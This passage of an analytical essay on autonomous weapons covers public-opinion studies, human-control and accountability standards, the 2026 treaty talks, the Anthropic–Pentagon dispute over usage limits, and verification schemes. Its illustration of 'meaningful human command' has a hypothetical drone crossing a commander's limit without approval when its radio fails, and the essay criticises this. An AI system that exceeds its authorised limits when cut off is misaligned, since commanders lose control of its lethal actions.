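The results on dignity bear on Sparrow's argument that killing by robot is disrespectful because the public regards it that way. A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues questioned 836 of the same participants about dignity. Those who cared more about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this link was weaker when that drone was safer for civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% said it was less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to, yet 71% saw no difference in dignity. Much of the hostility that Sparrow relies on could therefore fade if autonomous weapons proved more accurate than soldiers.

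Accuracy has a similar effect on opinion outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

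Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people in nine countries in January 2026 to find out who supports military AI. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions helped predict people's views mainly of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and much less their views of other military uses. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. They may think that their country needs the technology, despite its dangers, because its rivals will have it. The survey measured attitudes at one time, so it cannot show that any of these beliefs causes support.

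Automation might also soften public reactions to civilian deaths. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes six survey experiments by a researcher named Roblin, in which support for using force was highest when civilian deaths were accidental, lower when they were foreseeable, and lowest when they were intentional. If voters regard a machine's error as an accident, their government may lose less support than it would after a pilot's deliberate choice.

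### The missing views of enemies and victims

Nearly all these participants come from countries that might use such weapons or would watch their use from a distance. In the experiment on Boko Haram, Americans chose which drone to send to a Nigerian village, but Nigerians were not asked which they would rather have overhead. The nine-country survey included Taiwan and Finland, which have reason to fear attack, but respondents were asked which military uses of AI they supported, not whom they would blame after a strike on their own town. There appears to be no comparable experiment with victims or enemy soldiers.

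The nearest evidence comes from the experiment described earlier, in which American security experts thought retaliation for an accident that killed US troops was more justified if the rival's weapon used AI. In another study, the American public blamed a drone operator less as the drone became more autonomous. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a government that attributes an accident to an autonomous weapon could calm voters at home but anger the country that was attacked.

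Victims also lack the information that experimenters give their participants. A family whose house is bombed seldom knows whether a pilot, an analyst or a program picked the target. If the family holds the whole country responsible, it may not care which officer was on duty. Researchers could ask Ukrainians whom they blame, since they live under attack from drones that people steer and from some that may choose their own targets.

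## Rules meant to keep people in charge and answerable

Most proposed rules for military AI try to guarantee that a person is responsible for each attack, but they differ over when that person has to decide. An officer may approve each target, launch a weapon that finds its own targets, or certify a whole class of weapons long before anyone fires one. An officer who decides earlier usually knows less about who will be hit.

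### Five standards compared

| Standard | When a person decides | What that person must know | Evidence left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Before the attack, and during it if the situation changes | The target, the surroundings and how the weapon will behave | The approval and what the officer could see, if the army records them |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | When a commander chooses to use the weapon | The weapon's limits, the law and the rules of engagement | The order to use it, with training and test records |
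| Certification before deployment | Before the army fields the weapon | How it performed in realistic tests | Test reports and signatures, but nothing about a particular attack |
| Meaningful human command | When a commander gives the machine a mission and its limits | The purpose, the acceptable risk and what the machine can do | The orders and the machine's messages |
| Named accountable officer | When the officer takes on a function or delegates it | What they answer for and who is acting for them | Names, written delegations, inputs and outputs |

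Meaningful human control places the heaviest demands on the person closest to the attack, who must understand the weapon, direct it and be able to stop it well enough to answer for its effects. Governments have never agreed on how much understanding that takes. A strict reading requires someone to approve every target, while a looser one accepts that an officer who confines a weapon to a small area for a few minutes has control even if nobody can call it back. The UN's expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control", as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). In March 2026 American diplomats opposed the words "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care". An officer who honestly trusted an inaccurate target file could claim good faith, although "care" might still require the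 officer to check it.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy moves the decision to the moment when a commander chooses to use the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, the weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. An investigator could compare those limits with where the weapon went. Proving that an officer used too little judgment is much harder, because the directive sets no fixed minimum.

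Certification comes earlier still, when senior officials study how a weapon performs against an enemy trying to defeat it. Their signatures show who accepted which risk of error. But a certificate can go out of date. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that an update or retraining can leave an army using a different system from the one its lawyers reviewed. The setting can change too. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler imagines an algorithm that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile and is then used in the countryside, where the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life. The system works as certified, and Filler blames the person who relied on the certificate without considering the setting.

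Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong aim for machines that can plan. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the method. Their alternative, "meaningful human command", would treat a machine as one of those subordinates. The machine could even divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines.

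In one illustration, a robot vehicle is taking an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the robot to report back with a recommendation if a detour will add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The robot's message does not get through, so the robot takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves the decision after learning of it.

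Hepworth and colleagues present this as sound initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, but the same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a commander told a drone to ask before searching beyond a certain road, and it crossed without asking because the radio was dead. The commander's limit would have failed when it mattered most, and he could truthfully say he had never approved any attack that followed. The proposal also seeks accountability at the level of the whole unit, which would make it easier for each member to blame the others.

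Blycha and colleagues explain that Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for the actions, outcomes and decisions of every AI-enabled function. The officer may delegate authority, but each delegation and each handover of accountability must be documented. The officer also chooses how people will control the system, so the policy does not guarantee that a person approves each attack.

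Blycha and colleagues propose adding software that turns a commander's orders into rules, checks those rules before the weapon acts and blocks any attack that breaks them. For some attacks, it could require approval from several officers. If the weapon lost contact, its authorization to attack would end at preset limits of area and time. Those limits would have stopped the drone at the road. So far this is only a design, and they leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

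### Why a complete record does not make anyone answer

An army could record every decision and still have nobody answer for an unlawful attack. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. AI may well improve traceability, because software can log the information it used and the options it rejected, while a tired officer may remember neither.

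A log helps hold people accountable only if someone has the power to read it and the will to act on it. After the Minab strike, American investigators interviewed the people involved, but political leaders kept the findings secret, and they could have kept a better log secret too.

Holding people accountable also requires a rule that the recorded conduct broke. If a procedure is bad, a perfect log shows only that everyone followed it. The task force that killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter in Somalia kept a log and followed standard procedures.

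Logs can also direct attention to the wrong person. A log of approvals would show which officer clicked "approve" and how long he looked at the file, but probably not the meeting months earlier at which commanders decided how many files each officer had to clear. To hold those commanders accountable, investigators would need records of staffing levels, deadlines and the error rates the commanders agreed to accept.

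Accountability can also work with hardly any record. In Filler's example, a US Navy captain is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command without having to prove what she knew, because she was responsible for building a crew that could work safely without her. An army that applied this rule to targeting software could dismiss a general who gave his officers 20 seconds per target, but it could not fairly imprison him on that basis alone.

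Filler concludes that any accountability gap results from an institution's choice and is not inherent in the technology. That claim is too strong when nobody could have foreseen the fault, but it fits Minab and Somalia well.

### The treaty talks

A treaty could settle some of these questions for many armies at once. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so any member state can block one.

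In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

Most governments wanted to go further, and on 29 October 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The resolution put political pressure on the CCW but could not oblige its members to negotiate.

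States had proposed several timetables when the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, and wanted a treaty within a year. A group of 50 states led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiation during 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument.

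Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early on, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

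Anews reports that the experts now have two years to develop that instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, but Løvold points out that Russia and the United States can each veto that step too.

### Why governments disagree

Supporters think the general law of war needs more specific rules for a weapon whose user cannot foresee what it will hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable path. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and to restrict the rest. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for similar bans, according to Edwards' *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). Campaigners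 also want rules soon because the weapons are fairly cheap to make and could spread quickly (Excélsior, *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*).

The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. Some delegates in Geneva agreed that this law was sufficient. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions do apply to every weapon, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do already risks breaking them. But existing law does not specify how many targets one human decision may cover, or whether a person must check a target that software has found.

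Russia's conduct in Geneva is better documented than its reasons. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and diplomats told The Guardian that the delegation deliberately dragged out the talks. Russia was also fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. Advocacy groups believe that Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop the weapons.

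Israel voted against the resolution and opposed a timetable for binding rules, but its reasons are less clear. An AFP report in The Times of Israel says that countries with such technology are reluctant to accept constraints. That would fit Israel, which has had the Harpy for decades.

Other positions are unclear. According to Bot Mutiny, France and Germany joined the 50 states calling for a strict mandate to negotiate, but RBC-Ukraine, which also relays The Guardian's reporting, lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. China says it supports a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, which commits it to very little.

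Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months. But according to Morrow's evidence, treaties restrain enemies mainly when both have ratified them, so this one would probably do little to restrain either side in a war between a member and Russia. It would still define violations and give members' courts rules to enforce.

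### Limits set by a supplier

Companies can also restrict what armies do with their software. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models, but not for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, and the Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the military operates, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*.

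On 27 February 2026, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. This put at risk Anthropic's business with military contractors and a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

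Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government's measures against the company were "illegal and baseless" and punished it for criticising the government. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* notes that Lin considered the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law used in California applies only if the supplier has a hostile motive, but the appeals court decided that the second law has no such requirement. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation.

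The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the appeals ruling "completely validates the Department's position". Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still buy it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). No decision was known by early December.

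Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, make the best case against supplier limits. A supplier can change a model's behaviour with an update, withdraw the model during a war, or conceal why it refused a request. They argue that the state, which is legally answerable for the attack, should therefore control the restrictions, the logs and the final approval, and be able to replace one company's model with another's. But they also say that a model's output must never trigger lethal action directly. This rule is much like Anthropic's, but the state would enforce it, so it would help only if the state wanted it.

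A supplier's ban is also narrow. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude in March to support its bombing of Iran. Anthropic's ban covered fully autonomous weapons, so it didn't apply to these strikes, which people approved. A strike would have been within the company's terms even if the person approving it was rushed and relied on an outdated file.

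### What an enemy could check

An enemy would have little reason to trust a supplier's ban, since the enemy cannot see the contract and the army can change suppliers. It would also have trouble trusting a treaty that requires human approval, because a drone whose operator approves each target looks exactly like one that chooses its own, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight.

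Inspectors could compare the software on a sample of drones with an approved version, but an army could install different software after they left. Hardware is harder to change. A drone without the sensors and processor to recognise targets cannot select them, though many drones need similar parts to navigate when the enemy jams their signals. An army would also worry that inspectors from the other side might learn how to fool its recognition software.

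Secure logs would reveal less about an army's operations. Each entry would carry a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so altering one entry would change every later code. Each evening the army could give the latest code to a neutral state, which would learn nothing about operations from it. If a strike were later disputed, the army could open the log and prove that nobody had changed it since the code was handed over. This would not prove that the log was true or complete. A program could have entered an approval in an officer's name, and the army might have kept some drones off the system.

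Test data could help an enemy judge whether a bad strike was a mistake, though they cannot show that a person approved it. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon strikes protected buildings in fewer than one in 1,000 attacks, an army would need about 3,000 trials without an error. The enemy would also have to believe the tests were realistic, and the army might have to repeat them after a major update to the weapon.

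Declared operating zones are easier to check from outside. A government might announce that it will use one type of drone only in a given area of sea, only against warships, and only until the end of the month. If the drone hits a truck on land, the enemy knows that the government broke its promise or lost control of the weapon. For this to work, the promise must cover every use of that drone. If it covered only autonomous attacks, the government could say that a person had approved the strike on the truck, and the enemy could not tell whether the promise had been broken. The enemy also learns from the zones where it is safe, so armies will resist drawing them tightly.

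Even without the enemy's consent, soldiers can gather some evidence about whether a person chose a drone's target. They can take apart drones that crash, or jam a drone's radio and watch what it does. If the drone abandons one target and picks another while cut off, nobody approved the second, but if it continues to the first, an operator may have chosen that target before losing contact.

### The incentive to cheat

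An army gains most from secretly dropping human approval of targets when its radio links are often jammed or it has too few officers to approve all the targets it can find. Each side also has to worry that the other has already dropped the requirement.

The repeated game described earlier, with the same scores, gives a rough idea of how good the monitoring must be. Suppose a side that cheats secretly scores 5 a round until its enemy catches it, after which both abandon the rule for good. If q is the chance of catching a cheat in any round and w is again the weight on the next round, complying is at least as good as cheating when

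q ≥ (1 − w)/w

If w, the weight a side gives to the future, is 0.8, the enemy must have at least a 25% chance of catching a cheat each round. If w is 0.6, the chance must be at least 67%. If heavy jamming raises the gain from cheating from 5 to 7, the minimum chance at a w of 0.8 rises from 25% to 50%. Monitoring therefore has to improve at the same time as the fighting makes inspections harder.

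Declared zones are more likely to meet such a threshold than a promise that someone will think carefully before each attack, because the side hit by a strike in the wrong place can see where it landed. Human approval may be easier to enforce within a country. Courts, auditors and legislators can demand the logs, question the officers and count how many targets each officer had to review, if the law gives them that power and the government obeys it.
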